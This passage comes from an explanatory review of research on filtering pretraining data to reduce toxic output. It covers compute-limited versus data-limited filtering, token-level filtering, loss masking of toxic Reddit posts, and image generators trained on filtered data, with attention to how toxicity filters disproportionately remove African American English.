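None of the five studies of labelling and rewriting reports a test on AAE or any other dialect, so the size of the problem is unknown. Because SafeLM is public, researchers could measure the problem without another pretraining run. They could give the model both versions of the Groenwold tweets and compare the probability it assigns to the unsafe tag after each one.

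## Filtering with more computing power and after later training

Nearly all of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, while many commercial models are much larger and go through long post-training before release. Three studies from 2026 suggest how filtering might work under those conditions. None of them measured toxic language, and their largest model had 7 billion parameters, so applying their results to toxic language in larger models takes some extrapolation.

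### When the best filter is no filter

A filter leaves less text to train on. This hardly matters to a developer with only enough computing power to train on a small part of the web. A developer with enough computing power to train on more text than the filter leaves has to repeat the remaining text, and a model learns less from each repetition.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Christopher Mohri, John Duchi and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University studied the case where text is scarce. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied five filters to it:

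| Filter | Share of text left |
|---|---|
| Pages with at least two very common English words | 50.4% |
| Pages without much repetition | 45.3% |
| Pages in English | 28.2% |
| Imitation of RefinedWeb, which combines these and similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline, which also removes duplicates and selects for quality | 2.1% |

The researchers trained models of different sizes on each version of the data, repeating the text as often as needed, to find the lowest loss each version could reach with any amount of computing power. The test texts came from C4, from a set of educational web pages and from a set of synthetic texts.

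The 15-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered text never caught up with those trained on the four larger filtered versions. At 330 million parameters or more, models trained on unfiltered text reached a lower loss than those trained on any of the five filtered versions, given enough training. DCLM-Baseline had left only about 14 million tokens, so the researchers also tested it with 100 million tokens, and unfiltered text still did better.

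With larger collections, unfiltered text takes more passes to overtake the RefinedWeb version. For a model with 1 billion parameters, this took about one pass through 670 million tokens, three through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes.

Mohri and colleagues extrapolated this trend to a 240-trillion-token copy of Common Crawl. They predict that unfiltered text would overtake RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pretraining runs. They cite a forecast that runs will reach 10²⁹ operations by 2030. Their prediction is very uncertain because it covers a collection 24,000 times larger than any they tested. They expect filtering to remain important wherever computing power is the limiting factor.

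### Random strings and shuffled pages

The researchers also added two kinds of junk text to the unfiltered sample. One was random strings built from 10,000 invented words of three to eight letters, and the other was additional web pages with their words shuffled.

Both kinds harmed the smallest model, but they did less harm to larger models. Adding shuffled pages eventually improved the model with 330 million parameters, except when there was eight times as much shuffled text as ordinary text. Even in that case, the loss was still falling when training stopped. A shuffled page can still be informative because words like "France" and "Paris" still appear together.

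Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model has enough capacity to learn junk separately from everything else. They proved a version of this for a simple linear model, which can learn several tasks without interference between them if it has enough capacity and the tasks' inputs don't overlap.

They do not expect this to protect a model from false statements that look like ordinary text. A model that often reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" would learn the wrong capital. They found few such statements in a small check of four exam subjects, where pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered pages contradicting it by more than ten to one.

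### Why a larger model would still learn insults

The study measured loss and benchmark accuracy, not toxic output. Its conclusion that no filter is best therefore applies only to general performance.

More computing power brings a model's predictions closer to its training text, including the toxic parts. In the earlier example, "loser" follows "you are such a" 4 times in 100. A larger model might estimate that frequency more accurately, but nothing in its training would push the estimate below 4%.

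The theory in the paper can also be applied to this example. Let P be the share of the training examples with the continuation a developer wants. Let r be the proportion of unwanted examples that the filter keeps, divided by the proportion of wanted ones it keeps. For a large, well-trained model, filtering lowers the loss on the wanted continuation by

−ln( P + (1 − P) · r )

This is positive whenever r is below 1, meaning that the filter removes unwanted examples at a higher rate than wanted ones. Mohri and colleagues were writing about factual errors, but the formula also works for insults. If a filter keeps 90% of the passages with "darling" and 10% of those with "loser", r is 0.11 and the share of "loser" falls from 4% to about 0.5%. The formula doesn't depend on model size, so this benefit should remain as models grow.

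The study's results on general ability probably carry over better. They suggest that a large enough model could train on toxic pages without becoming worse at other things, and that discarding text will hurt performance more as computing power grows faster than the supply of text. Developers would then have less reason to use language and quality filters, most of which also disproportionately remove African American English (AAE). But Mohri and colleagues did not test any dialect.

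### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A developer can also discard less text by filtering more precisely. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi of Anthropic and Stanford and Alec Radford, an independent researcher, tried to remove medical knowledge from models while preserving knowledge of related subjects such as biology. They chose medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities.

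To label every token, they first used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into features that people can often interpret, and found 600 features related to medicine in Google's Gemma 2. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it activated one and was next to a medical token. They then trained a much smaller classifier to imitate these labels, since running Gemma on the whole corpus would have taken too much computing power.

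There were two ways to filter the medical tokens:

- **Loss masking** leaves the token in the text, but the training program ignores the model's prediction of it. The model can still use the token to predict later ones.
- **Removal** also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

The advantage over document filtering comes from how medical text is distributed. The researchers' document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Deleting the documents would discard the non-medical half as well. It would also leave medical tokens in many of the remaining documents, because 77% of all documents contained some.

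Rathi and Radford tested this with models of 521 million parameters, filtering between 3% and 50% of the tokens. At the same loss on medical text, token filtering consistently gave a lower loss on biology text.

### The effect of scale

The researchers measured how much medical ability a model had lost by calculating how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. To match the largest model trained with token removal, an unfiltered model would need less than a 7,000th of the computing, which they call a 7,000-fold compute slowdown. Document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30-fold. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

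The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology and medicine. Token filtering slightly reduced their scores in biology. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses.

Welbl and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison with toxicity. Their model with the strictest document filter was worse at predicting the most toxic text than an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. If both models trained on the same number of tokens, the slowdown was at least threefold, and it could be much larger. Without a series of models of different sizes, we can't tell whether the slowdown grows with scale.

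A 7,000-fold slowdown seems unlikely for toxicity, because a model can learn most of the words in an insult from harmless sentences. Medicine, by contrast, depends on many facts and specialised terms that a model can't easily work out from other text.

Filtering also has to start early. In the medical experiment, leaving the first 40% of training unfiltered made filtering about ten times less effective. Sam and colleagues found that introducing rewritten text later in training sometimes makes a model safer. The two results are compatible because their models were trained only on safe text until then.

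### What happens when the labels are wrong

Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. When they flipped more labels at random, filtering quickly became much less effective, although further errors mattered less once there were already many.

A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold, which removes more of the target text but also more harmless text. This worked in the experiment, particularly for larger models, because enough harmless text remained for the models to learn from. It may not work for African American English (AAE), because AAE makes up a fraction of 1% of most web corpora and too little might remain after filtering.

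The researchers also trained token classifiers with labels for whole sentences or documents, and these were only slightly worse as filters. This is encouraging for filtering toxicity, because most existing toxicity labels apply to whole comments. A token classifier trained on labels from a weaker classifier became more accurate than that classifier, while a document classifier did not.

However, this improvement depends on the labeling errors being inconsistent enough that a better model doesn't learn them. If annotators regularly label a dialect word toxic, a classifier can lower its loss by learning to repeat their mistake.

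### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A model without medical knowledge may still receive medical questions, and a developer may want it to decline them. Rathi and Radford therefore trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained with loss masking refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

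They attribute this to the unfamiliar words in medical questions, which a model filtered for toxicity could not rely on. Smaller models with token filtering were much worse than unfiltered ones at telling neurology from infectious disease because both subjects were unfamiliar.

### Token filtering with toxic Reddit posts

One earlier study, *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025), did apply loss masking to toxic language. The researchers continued the pretraining of Olmo-1B for about 4 billion tokens, 5% of which came from Reddit posts that had failed the Dolma corpus's toxicity filter.

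A toxicity classifier scored each sentence in these posts. Of the 212 million tokens, 97 million were in sentences that scored below 0.0001, and 34 million were in sentences that scored above 0.99. According to the classifier, deleting the posts would therefore discard almost three times as much clearly harmless text as clearly toxic text.

They compared ordinary training on the posts with two alternatives. One masked the loss on every sentence that might be toxic. The other penalised the model for giving a high probability to tokens in the most toxic sentences.

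Models trained with either alternative recognised toxic comments better than ordinarily trained models and wrote less toxic text. The model that had never seen the posts wrote the least toxic text but was the worst at recognising it. Training only on the harmless sentences did not improve recognition. The advantages of both alternatives remained after the researchers trained the models to follow instructions, which is some evidence that these advantages can survive later training.

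On harmless Reddit posts, perplexity was 17.14 with masking and 17.91 with the penalty, compared with 18.78 for the model that had seen none of the posts. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty pushed the model away from anything resembling Reddit.

### Whether token filtering could spare dialect

Filtering tokens would probably preserve much more AAE than deleting documents. If a classifier wrongly flagged one in every 200 words of harmless AAE at random, 78% of 300-word pages would contain at least one flagged word. A filter that deletes a page for a single match, as the C4 word list does, would remove all of those pages, while token filtering would affect 0.5% of the words.

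Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, found that heavy use of African American English (AAE) expressions can make toxicity analysis tools rate a speaker as substantially more toxic, even when the subject is nearly the same. A token filter could therefore keep the parts of a text that resemble standard English and drop the expressions that make it AAE. It could also drop reclaimed words. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which a widely used toxicity scorer rated many accounts belonging to prominent American drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

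The choice of method would decide how much harm these mistakes do. Take the sentence "I saw his ass yesterday", in which a filter might flag "ass":

- With loss masking, the model would not learn to write "ass" here, but it would still read the word and learn to predict what follows.
- With removal, it would see a placeholder and learn nothing about the expression.
- With a penalty, it would learn to avoid the expression.

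Loss masking therefore looks best for a developer who mainly wants a model to understand AAE. The filter would also have to mask single words or short phrases. Wang and colleagues masked whole sentences, and with that approach one mistake would stop the model from learning to write anything in the sentence, including its grammar.

Neither token-level study tested AAE or any other dialect. A first test could take little work, since researchers could run a token classifier on both versions of the Groenwold tweets and count the words it flags in each.

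### Image generators trained only on safe images

*No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of unsafe images that remain in training data after filtering. The researchers trained image generators, the main ones with 1.2 billion parameters, on up to about 8 million pictures, most of them made by other AI systems. They used a classifier called LlavaGuard to identify unsafe images, such as those with violence, nudity, weapons or hate, and varied the share of these images in the training data.

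They gave each model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of which were designed to produce unsafe images. They also fine-tuned every model on about 3,000 attractive images that four classifiers had all judged safe. The table shows the share of outputs that LlavaGuard flagged.

| Unsafe images in training data | Unsafe outputs | Unsafe outputs after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% |
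| 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% |

Filtering helped, but the model trained on no flagged images still produced unsafe ones 16.6% of the time. Nearly all of these came from the prompts designed to produce them. With harmless prompts, the rate was about 1% for every model.

Unsafe images that the filter missed don't explain the remainder. When the researchers kept only training images that all four classifiers considered safe, the rate was still 13.6%. With real photographs instead of synthetic images, it was 23.1%. The researchers suggest that a model can combine safe elements into an unsafe picture, much as someone who has seen people, knives and blood could imagine a stabbing.

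Using a larger model, with 3.6 billion parameters, made little difference. The rates were 16.3% after training on the filtered data and 19.7% after training on the data with 1.2% unsafe images.

The experiment also tested the effect of the share of unsafe images separately from the effect of their number, which the 4chan experiment could not do for toxic posts. With the same 96,000 unsafe images in the training data, 20.6% of outputs were unsafe when those images made up 1.2% of the data, and 26.2% were unsafe when they made up 9.6%. If language models behave similarly, the same number of toxic pages would produce less toxicity in a larger corpus, where they make up a smaller share of the text.

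Fine-tuning raised the rate for the fully filtered model by 8.7 percentage points, almost to the level that the model trained with 5% unsafe images had before fine-tuning. Filtering still helped somewhat, but the gap between the models trained on the cleanest and least clean data narrowed from 9.8 to 6.9 points.

The cleanest of these four models had the largest increase, but this could be due to chance. When Friedrich and colleagues repeated the pretraining on filtered data with five random seeds, the average rates ranged from 14.5% to 19.3%. The increase after fine-tuning is more reliable, since it appeared in every model.

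### How far the image results apply to text

The image generator result may not apply to language models. The generator relied on a separate text encoder, a model that interprets the prompt, which the researchers had not trained on filtered data. Replacing it with an encoder designed for safety lowered the filtered model's rate from 16.6% to 9.6%. A language model trained from scratch on filtered text has no separate component that can already interpret unsafe requests.

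Filtering the training data had the least clear effect on hateful images, the category closest to toxic language. They made up 0.57% of outputs when the data was filtered and 1.21% when it contained the highest share of unsafe images, but there was no significant trend across all the models. The effect on nudity was much more consistent. Hate in a picture often depends on context, which makes it harder both to filter and to detect.

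Friedrich and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on attractive images makes outputs more realistic, which can raise the measured unsafe rate regardless of what those images show. This may partly explain the fine-tuning result. It is unclear whether fine-tuning a language model would have a similar effect.

Language models do share the basic limitation that filtering leaves some unwanted output, as Welbl and colleagues found even with their strictest filter.

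The evidence on later training is mixed. Later training on harmless mathematics made the models in *Safety Pretraining* more willing to answer harmful requests. But in the 4chan experiment, fine-tuning on examples of good answers made the model trained only on C4 slightly less toxic. The content of the fine-tuning data probably matters as much as whether the developer filtered the pretraining data.

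The effects of filtering seem to last longer when it targets specialised knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes language models with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had removed text about biological threats from the training data. The models still resisted relearning the subject after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens about it. In the medical experiment, restoring a model's ability took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, a method that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. Toxic language is probably easier to relearn because it consists mostly of ordinary words.
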